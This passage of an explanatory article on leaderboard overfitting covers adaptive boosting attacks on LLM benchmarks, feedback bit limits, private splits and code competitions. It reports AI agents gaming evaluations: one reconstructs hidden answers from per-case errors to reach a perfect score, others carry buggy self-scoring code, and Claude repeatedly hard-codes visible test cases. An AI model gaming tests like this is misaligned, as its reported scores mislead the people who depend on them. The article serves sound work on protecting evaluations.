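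### What Frontier Ladder releases

Allouah and Duchi's Frontier Ladder lets users choose any weights but releases new information only after a clear improvement. The organizer keeps a list of score profiles, each with one score per criterion. For every submission, the organizer does the following.

1. Calculate its score on each criterion.
2. Find the weights under which it improves most on the stored profiles.
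3. Compare this improvement with a threshold, adding random noise to the comparison. If the improvement falls short, leave the list unchanged.
4. Otherwise, add noise to the submission's scores and store the result as a new profile.
5. Report the best stored score under the weights that the user requested.

The second step has to consider all the weights users are allowed to choose. Suppose the stored profile is $(0, 1)$ and a submission scores $(1, 0)$, where lower is better. If the current user cares only about the first criterion, the submission is useless to them, but it is perfect for a user who cares only about the second. An organizer who discarded it would later give that second user a wrong answer.

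The organizer can also publish the whole list of stored profiles, and the guarantee still requires about the same amount of data. The noise protects the hidden cases as it does in the Shaky Ladder.

Like the Shaky Ladder, this method proves what is possible but is hard to use with test sets of ordinary size. With two criteria, 10,000 hidden cases, 4,000 submissions, an allowed error of 10 points and a 5% chance of failure, the settings in the proof would add noise with a standard deviation more than 20 times the whole range of scores. The guarantee therefore holds only with far more data. Allouah and Duchi leave open whether a simpler rule could work with realistic amounts of data.

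### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi tested whether the problem arises in practice by running the attack described earlier under two kinds of feedback. The attack uses random rules, which they call routers, to send each question to one of two language models. They chose two models with complementary strengths on separate questions and looked up stored results instead of running the models.

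Single-score feedback revealed only new records in the overall score, as before. Pareto feedback revealed a router's task scores unless an earlier submission dominated it. The attacker made up to 32,768 submissions, using the same routers under both types of feedback.

The table gives the average number of random routers that received feedback and the share of 250 trials that produced a false winner. A false winner is a final router that ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

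| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | Routers with feedback: single score | Routers with feedback: Pareto | False winners: single score | False winners: Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 2.2 | 1,018 | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 2.3 | 529 | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 0.008 | 12,964 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM | 6 | 1,278 | 1.8 | 1,787 | 61.2% | 100% |

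On average, false winners appeared in 48.5% of trials with single-score feedback and 95.2% with Pareto feedback. The final router did not rank first on the held-out questions in any trial. Measured at the worst tenth of trials, the largest difference between the reported best score and the best held-out score averaged 8.4 points with Pareto feedback, about twice the single-score figure.

The effect of using several criteria is clearest on HELM Lite. Random routers almost never beat the best real model's overall score, so the attacker learned almost nothing from single-score feedback. But more than a third of them had a combination of task scores that no earlier submission dominated. With Pareto feedback, the final router's average rank was 1.02 on the reused questions and 4.06 on the held-out ones.

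The high single-score rates on the other three benchmarks probably have a different cause. Only about two routers received feedback, too few for a vote to gain much. More likely, the best of thousands of routers set a record by luck and the final router mostly copied it. The Open LLM comparison also included only seven real models, so first place was easier to reach than on HELM Capabilities, which included 68.

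Requiring a minimum improvement before releasing feedback reduced false winners, but less so with several criteria. On HELM Capabilities, Allouah and Duchi released feedback only if a router beat every earlier submission by more than 0.5 points. Single-score feedback required this margin under the fixed weights, while Pareto feedback required it under at least one choice of weights. The false-winner rate fell to 8.4% with single-score feedback but only to 66.8% with Pareto feedback. Larger margins reduced it further, but very large ones also hid real improvements, which made the reported best scores less accurate.

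### Whether ordinary development has the same problem

Allouah and Duchi say their attacks don't show how often ordinary model development runs into this weakness. Random routers are unusually good at trading performance on one task for performance on another. If most new models are either better than earlier ones on nearly every task or worse on nearly every task, far fewer will become best at something by luck. To find out, researchers would have to trace which comparisons influenced later models and then test those models on fresh data. The reassuring evidence from ImageNet doesn't settle the question, because ImageNet researchers mainly followed one score.

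Some tools for improving AI systems respond to many separate results. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that improves the prompts of a language-model system. A second model reads the system's outputs and the feedback on them, then rewrites a prompt. The program keeps track of the candidate versions of the system that score best on at least one validation case, and usually picks one of these to revise next. With 100 validation cases, a candidate can qualify on any of the 100. The program uses only the average score to choose the final version.

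Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) tested GEPA in ordinary use with the DeepSeek V4 Flash model in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*. On mathematics problems, scores rose by 6.0 points on 100 validation cases but by only 4.4 points on unseen problems. On questions that required information from several documents, scores rose by 1.3 points in validation but fell by 0.8 on unseen questions, a drop within the range of chance.

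They also tested SkillOpt, which accepts a change only if it improves a single average score. It gained 6.0 points on 50 mathematics problems, but only 0.4 on unseen ones. They estimate that choosing the best of 20 equally good candidates would typically show a gain of 6.2 points on a set that small. So the main danger in these searches was luck on small validation sets, whether the tool used one score or many. GEPA fully evaluated only three to nine candidates in these DeepSeek runs, so we can infer little from them about an agent that makes thousands of submissions.

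### Counting feedback in bits

An organizer can compare different kinds of feedback by counting bits. A response with $R$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 R$ bits, which is one bit for a yes-or-no answer and about 6.7 bits for a whole-number score from 0 to 100. If these limits add up to $L$ bits over all of an entrant's submissions, there are at most $2^L$ possible histories of feedback.

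Víctor Gallego uses this count in *Gaming Without an Attacker* to limit how far a score can exceed the true one. For scores between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no submission's score is too high by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{(L+1)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This bound has the same form as the earlier one, with $2^L$ possible histories in place of $M$. It assumes that the organizer draws the $n$ cases at random.

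Gallego applies it to a ten-step search for faster graphics-chip programs, allowing a 5% chance of failure. A case here is a test configuration, such as a particular problem size. If each step returns only whether the new program beat the old one, $L$ is 10, and certifying the result to within a tenth of the score range takes about 530 configurations. If each step instead returns full numbers for three configurations, Gallego counts 64 bits for each, or 1,920 bits over the ten steps, and about 67,000 configurations are needed. The actual tests used three configurations, so the margin exceeds the whole score range even with yes-or-no feedback.

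The figure of 67,000 assumes that the organizer tests 67,000 configurations but still returns only three numbers per step. If the organizer returned a separate number for each configuration, $L$ would grow in proportion to $n$ and the two would cancel in the formula, so the margin would stay at about 15 times the score range however many configurations the organizer added.

The next table applies the same formula to a contest with 100 submissions, a margin of 5 points and a 5% chance of failure.

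| Feedback on each submission | Bits per submission | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it beat the previous best | 1 | 14,600 |
| One score in whole points | 6.7 | 93,000 |
| Ten task scores in whole points | 67 | 924,000 |
| Right or wrong for every case | $n$ | No number is enough |

These numbers are sufficient to guarantee protection against every possible strategy. An organizer who wants only to limit the known boosting attack to 5 points needs about 4,000 cases when reporting one score per submission and 40,000 when reporting ten. The bit count is most useful for comparing kinds of feedback and identifying those that no amount of data can make safe.

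The same applies to messages that don't look like scores. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a one-line response from an online judge, a system that tests programs automatically. The response gives the reason for a failure, the number of the test case where it happened and a score out of 100. With four possible reasons, 50 test cases and 101 scores, the line can carry up to 14.3 bits, about twice as many as the score alone. As with running times, an entrant can choose what these bits reveal by writing a program that fails in different ways on different inputs.

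### What to show entrants for debugging

Numerical errors on individual cases are especially revealing. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, describes an agent that had to predict fluid flow behind a cylinder. During development of the benchmark, the hidden test returned the absolute error on each case. If a case asks for one number, a submitter can work out the answer from the errors on two guesses, 0 and 1. The agent similarly treated the errors as equations and reconstructed the hidden answers over more than 400 submissions. Its table of stored answers scored a perfect 1.000, while the best observed submission based on physics scored 0.165.

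The developers revised or excluded the tasks where agents had found such shortcuts. Their remedies included combining results that could reveal hidden answers, limiting the number of submissions, and requiring a wait between them. They say these measures reduce the leaks they found but can't stop every adaptive attack.

However, withholding all detail can make a system harder to improve. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA to improve an agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations. They compared feedback consisting of a single number with detailed feedback, which covered each criterion separately, such as whether a source supported the claim it was cited for, and gave written reasons for the weakest citations. On 120 tasks about other topics, the agent's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.075 with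 detailed feedback and fell by 0.021 with the single number. Each figure is an average of only two runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

This seems to conflict with Bertran and colleagues' finding that agents did just as well with yes-or-no answers. The tasks may explain the difference. In their experiments, a training program could learn the details from labeled examples, while a model that rewrites prompts depends on the feedback to learn what went wrong.

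The detailed feedback in the citation experiment came from 24 training tasks, and another 24 tasks were used to choose between prompts. Neither set shared topics with the final test. In the main run, nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of training questions with their answers. The copied answers didn't help even on those questions, where the score rose by 0.090, compared with 0.079 on 500 tasks about new topics. Showing this required test tasks that had not been used for feedback.

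A contest organizer can divide the data in the same way. Entrants get practice cases with labels, per-case errors and full error messages, and can run them as often as they like. The public set returns a single rounded score, or reports only clear improvements. *EdgeBench* uses two separate containers, which are isolated computing environments. The agent works in one with local testing tools, and the other holds the hidden cases and returns only the feedback that the task allows.

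Publishing some cases for practice weakens a hidden test set much less than giving detailed feedback on it. If an organizer publishes 1,000 of 10,000 hidden cases, entrants can study those in any detail they like, and the margins of error for scores on the remaining 9,000 widen by only about 5%. Reporting per-case results on all 10,000 would leave the organizer with no guarantee against overfitting.

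Some messages about real submissions are also safe. A compiler error reveals nothing about the hidden cases if the organizer compiles the program without access to them. If an error occurs while the program runs on a hidden case, the organizer should report only that the submission failed and let the entrant look for the cause on practice cases.

If the contest has several criteria, the organizer can fix their weights in advance and report only the total. If entrants or users need separate scores on the hidden set, the organizer can reasonably count each score as a submission. An organizer who would allow 100 submissions with a single score each should then allow only ten submissions with ten scores each.

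## Private splits and final rounds

Submission limits and coarse feedback slow overfitting to the public set. An organizer can also accept that entrants will overfit it, and award the prizes based on private cases for which entrants have never received feedback.

### How Kaggle divides the test cases

According to Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*, part of a handbook for entrants, Kaggle usually splits the test set at random into public and private parts. Entrants can't tell which cases count toward the public score. Before the contest ends, each team can pick two submissions for final scoring. Kaggle then ranks the teams by how these submissions score on the private part, as Packt explains.

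Some platforms calculate the private score as soon as a submission arrives. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and contests, calculates both scores at once but displays only the public one, according to its *Understanding the leaderboard*. This is as safe as calculating the private score at the end, provided that entrants receive nothing that depends on the private cases, not even an error message.

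The final score should also leave out the public cases. In DrivenData's *Is the leaderboard test set the final test set?*, staff said that one contest's final ranking used the entire test set, including the public portion, which is generally between a third and a half of the cases. Overfitting to the public cases then carries over into the final score. Suppose half of 10,000 yes-or-no cases are public. With 100 submissions, Zheng's version of the boosting attack gains 4.5 points on the public half, and so about 2.2 points in a final ranking on all the cases. An AIcrowd contest avoided this. Its organizers said in *How does the evaluation happen for Private Leaderboard?* that the final score would use only the 40% of the test data left out of the public leaderboard.

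### Why the number of submissions drops out

Imagine that the organizer draws the private cases only after every team has named its finalists. The finalists are then fixed entries in the sense of Hoeffding's inequality, whatever the teams learned from the public set. It makes no difference if the organizer draws the private cases earlier and locks them away, as long as no information about them gets out. Let $m$ be the number of finalists from all teams together and $n_p$ the number of private cases. With probability $1-\delta$, every finalist's private score is within

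$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2n_p}}$$

of its true score. The number of submissions, $k$, does not appear in the formula. The table gives the margin in percentage points for 95% confidence.

| Finalists ($m$) | 100 private cases | 1,000 private cases | 10,000 private cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 20.4 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 23.0 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 27.6 | 8.7 | 2.8 |

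Suppose an entrant runs the original boosting attack on the contest with 4,000 labels, which now uses 2,000 for the public score and keeps 2,000 private. After 4,000 random lists, the majority vote has a public score of about 79%, because a smaller public set is easier to fit. If the entrant chooses the vote as a finalist, it scores 50% on the private labels, give or take about a point.

The guarantee holds only if teams choose their finalists before learning any private scores. The private cases must also be independent of the public ones, so related cases belong in the same part of the split, just as they belong in the same slice when an organizer scores submissions in batches.

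Even under these conditions, the winner's private score tends to be slightly too high, because luck helps to decide who wins. With 1,000 unrelated and equally good finalists near 50% accuracy and 10,000 private cases, the best private score would be about 1.6 points above the winner's true accuracy. This hardly matters for awarding a prize, but an organizer who wants to publish an accurate figure for the winning model should score that model alone on a third set.

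### Ranking every submission by its private score

Some organizers skip the selection of final submissions and rank each team by its best private score. The AIcrowd contest just mentioned took all submissions into account, and so did the contest discussed in DrivenData's *Submission, which submission do you take as a final score*. An entrant there pointed out that a team could exploit this rule by submitting the same model with decision thresholds of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, and would then be ranked by whichever threshold scored best on the private labels.

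In another thread, an entrant objected that this makes the contest something like a lottery, in which whoever holds the most tickets may win. DrivenData replied that each team has a limited number of submissions. The entrant also said that a team's best private score might belong to a submission whose code the team had not saved in reproducible form.

The boosting attack still fails under this rule because nobody sees a private score until the contest ends. But every submission is now effectively a finalist, so luck again inflates the best of $k$ scores. In the example above, the best of the 4,000 random lists would score about 54% on the private labels.

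Whether DrivenData's answer is good enough depends on the submission limit. Suppose a team's submissions are unrelated and equally good, with true accuracies near 50%, and the private set has 10,000 cases. The better of two finalists gains about 0.3 points by luck, the best of 13 submissions (about a month's worth at three per week) gains 0.8, and the best of an agent's 5,000 submissions gains 1.8. Similar submissions gain less, but an agent can deliberately vary its submissions to gain more. Choosing finalists removes this advantage with almost no extra work for the organizer.

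### How large the private set should be

The private set determines the prizes, so it should usually be the larger one. In the photo contest described earlier, Kaggle kept 70% of the test cases private. Moderate changes to the split add little noise to private scores. With 10,000 yes-or-no cases in total, a private score near 50% has a standard deviation of 0.60 points if 70% of the cases are private and 0.71 points if half of them are. A very small public set does more harm, because teams choose their finalists by public score and would more often choose the wrong ones.

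As with any two entries, the difference between two finalists' private scores has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{d/n_p}$, where $d$ is the share of cases on which they differ. For the better one to come out ahead about 98% of the time, the true difference $\Delta$ must be two standard deviations, which requires

$$n_p = \frac{4d}{\Delta^2}.$$

A small private set gives an unbiased but noisy ranking. If two models disagree on 5% of cases, the organizer needs 2,000 private cases to tell them apart when one is better by one percentage point, 8,000 for half a point and 200,000 for a tenth of a point. With only 200 private cases, a model that is one point better would score higher about 74% of the time.

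Winners of the ARC Prize, the contest of abstract visual puzzles, have often been that close. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the teams in second to fifth place in 2024 scored 40%, 40%, 37% and 37% on 100 hidden tasks. If two equally good entries disagreed on 20 of those tasks, their scores would differ by 3 points or more about half the time. In 2025 the fourth- and fifth-place entries scored 6.67% and 6.53%, and each won $5,000. Paying equal prizes for neighboring places is a sensible way to keep such small differences from mattering.

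### Using one private set for several years

ARC Prize uses the same words differently. Its puzzles come from the ARC-AGI benchmark, whose "public" tasks are practice data because anyone can download them with their answers. The first version, ARC-AGI-1, had 400 public training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks, 100 "semi-private" tasks and 100 "private" tasks. The semi-private tasks tested commercial models, which run on their makers' computers. The private tasks were for programs that run without internet access.

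The 100 private tasks were unpublished, but they were a public set in the sense used here because entrants saw their scores on them during the contest. Chollet and colleagues report that the set had not changed since 2019 and had been used for leaderboard scores in all four ARC-AGI contests. The 10,000 reported scores mentioned earlier are only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since the 2024 contest alone received 17,789 entries. Chollet and colleagues warned of a significant risk of overfitting and proposed a larger set for the leaderboard and another for the final ranking.

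ARC Prize made this change in 2025 with a new version, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the semi-private and private sets have 120 tasks each. Scores on the semi-private set determined the leaderboard during the contest, which received 15,154 entries. Under the contest rules (ARC Prize, 2025), the organizers reported final results on the private set once, after the contest closed.

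Teams also had to publish their code before they received their private scores. This stops a team from deciding to keep its method secret after seeing its result, but it does not prevent overfitting. In 2024 the team with the highest score, 55.5%, chose not to publish and was ineligible for a prize.

Separate sets also limit the damage from leaks. The organizers have sent semi-private tasks to commercial AI services, whose operators could in principle store them, and Chollet and colleagues acknowledge some risk of a leak. Such a leak would distort the leaderboard but would not expose the private tasks. ARC Prize takes donations from AI laboratories but says that sponsors get no privileged access to either set.

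The 2024 report says that two separate sets eliminate the risk of overfitting to the private one, which is true for one contest. If the organizers reuse the private set the next year, the new entrants have seen last year's results, so their finalists are no longer fixed independently of the private cases. The loss of protection depends on how much the organizers published.

Suppose a contest has 200 finalists and 10,000 private cases. In the first year, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 2.1 points. If the organizer publishes all 200 exact scores and reuses the set, the worst-case margin for the next year's 200 finalists grows to 30 points. If the organizer names only the top three teams, in order and without scores, there are about 7.9 million possible announcements, so the margin grows only to 3.5 points. After three such announcements, it is 5.3 points.

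The figure of 30 points covers every conceivable strategy. The boosting attack would need all 200 finalists to be random lists, and would still gain only 4.5 points from the published scores. Error is more likely to arise because next year's entrants start from last year's winning program, which won partly by luck on the same cases. The 2025 ARC Prize winner did build on the 2024 winner's program, but the organizers had replaced the tasks in between, so any luck in the older program's score did not carry over.

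Chollet and colleagues describe another problem that a private split can't solve. A model that has never seen the private tasks can still do well on them if they closely resemble public tasks it was trained on. When they tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, they presented the puzzles as grids of numbers and did not mention ARC tasks or colors. The model's reasoning still used the correct ARC colors, such as green for 3 and magenta for 6. They conclude that its training probably included a lot of ARC data.

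This does not create an overfitting gap as defined here, since the model would do equally well on fresh tasks of the same kind. The private score would accurately measure skill at ARC puzzles but would be a misleading measure of the general ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Chollet and colleagues can't say how large the effect is. In response, they developed ARC-AGI-3, a new format that uses interactive environments instead of static puzzles.

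### Splitting the data inside an agent's search

An agent can apply the same idea to its own search before it submits anything. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AIRA2* with an agent from Meta on 30 past Kaggle contests. The agent keeps a population of candidate programs. Eight copies of a language model, each with its own graphics processor, repeatedly modify or combine the better ones.

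Before the search starts, the system divides the labeled data at random. The agent trains its models on 80%. Another 10% is the search set, which serves as a public set. A separate program scores each candidate on it, and the agent sees the score but not the labels. The last 10% is the selection set, which the system uses only after the search ends, to choose the final entry. The split stays fixed, so all candidates are scored on the same cases. Hambardzumyan and colleagues call this Hidden Consistent Evaluation.

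For comparison, the agent also chose its own validation data and reported its own scores, as in earlier systems. Final entries were measured by the percentile rank they would have had on the contest's Kaggle leaderboard, with 100 as the top.

| Scoring during the search | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden and consistent | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Reported by the agent | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

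Hambardzumyan and colleagues state the benefit of hidden scoring as 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, but the averages in their table differ by 15.0 and 19.7. Each average has a standard error of about 4 points. Both sets of figures support the same conclusion, that the agent with hidden scoring kept improving for three days, even though it gave up a fifth of its training data, while the agent that scored itself stopped improving after the first day.

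Earlier researchers had seen agents get worse in long searches and blamed overfitting. To check this, Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared choosing the final entry by its score on the selection set with choosing it by its score on the search set, which the agent had been trying to raise. If the agent had been overfitting to the search set, entries chosen by search score should have become worse on the real test as the search went on. They kept getting better, and choosing by the selection set made only a marginal difference.

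Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore attribute the earlier decline to noisy scoring. When each candidate gets its own validation split, a mediocre program can look excellent because its split was easy. Some programs also had bugs in their scoring code that gave a perfect score on any data. The search treats such a program as the best so far and builds on it, and no correctly scored candidate can overtake it.

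The comparison simultaneously fixed the split, hid the labels, moved scoring outside the agent's control and used a separate set for final selection. Since the separate selection set made little difference, most of the benefit probably came from consistent external scoring. This supports keeping the scoring program away from the agent, but it is weaker evidence that a search set can survive heavy use. On tasks with long training times, Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent on one processor can test about 1 to 20 candidates a day, so eight processors would test at most about 480 in three days.

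### Final rounds on a larger set

When contestants submit programs, the organizer can run the finalists on many more cases than the leaderboard uses. AtCoder does this in its long contests but uses the leaderboard to decide its four-hour ones, according to Imajuku and colleagues.

An entrant who tunes a program to the leaderboard cases gains nothing from it in the final of a long contest, but in a short contest any gain on those cases counts. An agent can also make far more attempts in four hours than a person can.

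Under AtCoder's rules for Heuristic Contest 063, the ranking during the contest is provisional, and a system test uses more inputs, none of which were used for the provisional ranking. The test covers only each entrant's last submission that compiled, so every entrant has exactly one final program and no selection form is needed. An entrant whose best program is an earlier one has to resubmit it before the contest ends.

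Some contests score the warm-up and final phases on entirely separate data. *Timeline* (2025), the schedule of a contest on brain recordings, describes a two-month warm-up with unlimited submissions, scored on a validation set with a leaderboard. In the final phase, teams could submit a limited number of programs per day for an unreleased test set, and the organizers released final scores and rankings only after the deadline. Unlimited warm-up submissions can't cause overfitting to the test set, because they aren't scored on it.

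Few entries usually reach such a final. Grand Challenge's *Statistics* for a medical imaging contest lists 229 submissions in the open development phase of one task and 18 in its closed test. For the other task, the counts are 102 and 13. By the formula for luck among unrelated entries, cutting the entries from 229 to 18 reduces the error in the best score by only about a quarter. The greater benefit is that the development scores contain no information about the closed test.

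An organizer can save computing time by adding another stage. Suppose 1,000 finalists each run on 1,000 private cases, and then the best ten run on 20,000 new ones. This takes 1.2 million runs, compared with 20 million for testing all finalists on 20,000 cases. The margin of error for the last ten is about 1.2 points. Their ranking should use only the new cases, because luck on the first 1,000 helped decide which ten advanced.

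Admitting only the entrants with the best public scores to the final is riskier than admitting everyone. If several have overfitted the public set, they can take places from better entries. Kaggle and AtCoder avoid this problem by giving every entrant a place in the final.

### Fresh cases for the finalists

The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, the 2026 neural-network contest described earlier, generates new test cases for its final evaluation. (ARC here is the Alignment Research Center, which is unrelated to ARC Prize.) Each test case is a network with random weights, so the organizers can produce more from the same distribution at any time. In the first phase, they used 50 private networks to monitor overfitting. To decide the prizes, AIcrowd promised to run up to two submissions per team on networks generated from new secret seeds, the numbers that determine the random weights. AIcrowd's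 *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026) confirms that no score from the public networks carries over.

An early version of the contest page allowed one finalist per team. If a team does not choose, AIcrowd takes its two highest-ranked submissions on the public leaderboard, which are the ones most likely to have benefited from luck or overfitting. A careful team would compare its candidates on networks it generated itself.

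Fifty networks are too few to rank close entries reliably. One entrant's write-up on AIcrowd's forum reports an average score of $1.55 \times 10^{-7}$, where lower is better, with the middle half of the networks between $0.98 \times 10^{-7}$ and $1.94 \times 10^{-7}$. If the scores were roughly normal, the average over 50 networks would have a standard error of about 6%. Two of the strong entries listed in *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the methods, were also about 6% apart. Part of this noise cancels when entries are compared, because they all run on the same networks. If the difference between two entries still had a standard deviation of 30% of the score across networks, it would take 900 networks for a 2% gap to equal two standard errors.

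The organizers decided not to fix the number of final networks in advance. AIcrowd said it would use enough networks to distinguish closely matched finalists reliably. If the finalists were still too close, AIcrowd promised on its contest page to add more networks first, then use other measures such as how much computation each entry used.

Adding cases until two entries differ significantly makes a false difference more likely. If the organizer tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, two equally good entries will appear different about 14% of the time. The organizer should therefore announce the batch sizes and a stricter threshold beforehand. Choosing the number of cases from the spread of scores on old networks avoids the problem, because those scores are independent of luck on the new ones.

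A final on many fresh cases also reveals rare failures, so it rewards entrants who guard against them. If a program fails on 1% of networks, there is a 60% chance that it will fail on none of 50 public networks, but it will fail on about ten of 1,000 fresh ones. In this contest, a failed network counts as if the entrant had predicted zero everywhere. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that one entrant gave up some accuracy to stay within the computing budget on difficult networks, reasoning that a single failure would hurt the score far more than a small average gain would help it. Another designed a program to be "private-safe", meaning that it did not try to recognize public networks and left enough room in the budget for the worst case.

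### Data from after the deadline

When an organizer can't generate the data, the strongest final round uses cases that did not exist when the finalists were fixed. Nobody can have leaked these cases, no language model can have trained on them, and no program can contain stored answers to them. A private split gives the same mathematical guarantee only if it has stayed secret.

Mathematics competitions provide new data every year, so *VibeTraining-Bench* could test models on the 2026 AIME problems. Laboratories can also make new measurements, like those that decided the DREAM contest on kinase inhibitors. The main weakness of new data is that there is usually little of it. Both 30 AIME problems and 394 kinase measurements are too few to separate closely matched entries.

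Forecasting contests often divide the data by time. In M5, a contest to predict retail sales, forecasts for the public leaderboard started after day 1,913 and those for the private one after day 1,941 (Packt, *Assembling public and private predictions*, 2023). Entrants therefore had to forecast a later period than the one they got feedback on. The sales data for both periods already existed, so the security of the final depended on how securely the organizers stored the data.

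A split by time tests what users of a forecast care about, but it makes the final harder to interpret. If an entry does worse in the later period, it may have overfitted the earlier one, or the market may have changed. There is also less evidence than the number of sales figures suggests, because a holiday or a price change can affect thousands of products in the same week. A single four-week final is in some respects a sample of one. Several final periods would give a more reliable ranking, but entrants would have to wait longer for it.

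### Computing, waiting and lost entries

Running a final takes a lot of computing. In an optimization contest with 1,000 entrants, testing one submission from each on 2,000 cases at two seconds per case takes about 1,100 hours of processor time. That is manageable, but running 20 submissions from every entrant would take 22,000 hours. The second phase of the White-Box challenge allowed up to 120 seconds per network, so testing 200 finalists on 1,000 networks could take up to 6,700 hours. The organizers must also compute the correct answers, which they do by running each new network on many random inputs.

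Entrants also have to wait for the results. When the second phase of the White-Box challenge opened, AIcrowd was still running the final evaluation of the first. Its schedule for the second phase left about four weeks between the last submission and the announcement of the winners. *Winner of the RecoGym 100 Challenge*, the results page of a contest on simulated recommendations, attributes a delay to a tight race. The organizers had run more than 100 simulations on the most competitive entries.

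Teams also do worse when they choose the wrong submissions for final scoring. An entrant on Zindi's forum describes choosing the two submissions with the best scores, then finding that a third, which had never looked promising, did better in the final.

Much of the gap between a team's finalists and its best unchosen submission is due to luck, which raises the best private score among the unchosen entries. Suppose a team has 100 equally good submissions and chooses two at random. There is a 98% chance that the best private score will belong to one of the other 98. With 1,000 private cases and unrelated submissions near 50% accuracy, the best of those 98 will score on average about 3 percentage points higher than the better finalist.

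Where the submissions really differ, allowing more finalists helps and reduces accuracy only slightly. With 500 teams and 10,000 private cases, going from one finalist per team to ten widens the margin of error from 2.2 to 2.5 points. It also multiplies the computing time by ten and gives teams that use all ten places a somewhat better chance of a lucky score than teams that use one. Two finalists are a reasonable compromise, since a team can enter both its best public submission and the one it trusts most from its own tests.

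## Running submitted code on unseen data

In an ordinary prediction contest, entrants can study the test inputs, train on them and change one answer at a time. A code competition prevents much of this because the organizer runs each submitted program on inputs its author has never seen. But entrants can still learn from their scores, and they can write programs that recognize test settings they have guessed.

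### How a code competition works

ARC Prize ran two code competitions on Kaggle from March 25 to November 2, 2026. In one, programs solved the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles described earlier. In the other, they played ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games with no stated rules or goal. According to ARC Prize's guide for entrants, a submission to the games contest goes through four steps.

1. The entrant edits a Python file that chooses each action in a game, and tests it at home on practice games.
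2. One command packages the program as a notebook, a document that contains runnable code, and uploads it to Kaggle with a choice of processor.
3. Kaggle runs the notebook to check that it finishes without errors.
4. The entrant clicks a button, and Kaggle runs the notebook again on the hidden games and posts the score.

The program has no internet access while Kaggle scores it, so it can't call a commercial language model, look anything up or send the hidden games back to the entrant. Everything it needs has to fit on Kaggle's hardware, and it has to finish within the time limit. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a puzzle entry that had 12 hours on four Nvidia L4 graphics processors and a games entry that had nine hours on one larger processor. Both used an open language model with 176 billion parameters, which Frieder had to compress heavily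 to fit on the hardware.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* explains that a program in the puzzle contest gives two answers for each test grid and gets the point if either is exactly right. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the best program scored 91.25% on the private puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Programs can therefore score well even when they run offline on limited hardware.

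Stanford's Predictive AI Evaluation Competition, which ran from September 1 to November 30, 2026, gave programs more contact with the outside world. Entrants had to predict whether an AI system had answered a question correctly. They uploaded a ZIP file containing a function called `predict`, which the platform called once for each prediction. The function received a description of the system and the question and returned a probability. The platform offered no training step, so entrants had to train their models beforehand.

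Stanford AIMS blocked all network traffic except calls to language models from five companies, and rejected programs that used those companies' web search. The platform scored each submission on a new sample of up to 1,000 recorded responses that it had never released. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so a program that always answered 0.5 scored 0.25.

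Entrants paid for the language-model calls through their own accounts. This could expose hidden questions, because a program has to send a question to an outside model to get an answer, and the entrant's account may keep a record of it. The organizer can avoid this by providing the accounts or by prohibiting outside calls, as ARC Prize does.

Running submitted programs takes much longer than checking lists of answers, so run time can limit submissions more tightly than the official cap. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence added a contest for AI models in 2026, with three problems in each six-hour session. IOAI (2026) allowed 50 submissions per problem and aimed for runs of less than 30 minutes. If a model's submissions ran one at a time and each took 30 minutes, only 12 would fit into a session, although the rules allowed 150.

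Computing costs give the organizer another reason to limit submissions. ARC Prize received 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams in 2025. That is about ten per team over seven months, though the average doesn't show how many the most active team submitted. At the 2026 limit of 12 hours each, 15,154 entries would take up to 182,000 hours to run.

### What hidden inputs prevent

Hiding the test inputs prevents entrants from labeling them by hand. In a forum thread on Zindi (2025), one competitor accused another of labeling test cases in a crop-mapping contest and then training a model on them. The accused denied it. Such disputes are hard to settle because a list of correct answers looks the same whether a model or a person produced it.

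Hidden inputs also keep entrants from training on the test cases before they submit, though a program can still learn while it runs. Frieder's agents tested ideas about each game, saved confirmed rules to files, and used those files later in the same run. This is a legitimate way to solve an unfamiliar game, but the organizer should delete the files after each run so that the next submission can't use them.

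Requiring code instead of a list of answers also makes it much harder to change single answers. An entrant who submits a list can change the answer to case 17 and see whether the score rises. To do the same with code, the entrant would have to write a program that recognizes case 17 without having seen any of the test inputs.

Kaggle usually provides a few sample test cases so that entrants can check that their programs run, then replaces them with the hidden set for scoring. AI agents don't always take this into account. Entrants in a 2026 contest on the geology of oil and gas wells had to predict a measurement of rock thickness along the far part of a horizontal well from the well's path and gamma-ray readings, according to the contest write-up, *ROGII*. In *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal*, Lukyanenko reports that agents wrote essentially all of the code for an entry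 that finished 93rd out of more than 6,000. Claude repeatedly tried to write the three visible test wells directly into the program, even though Kaggle would replace them.

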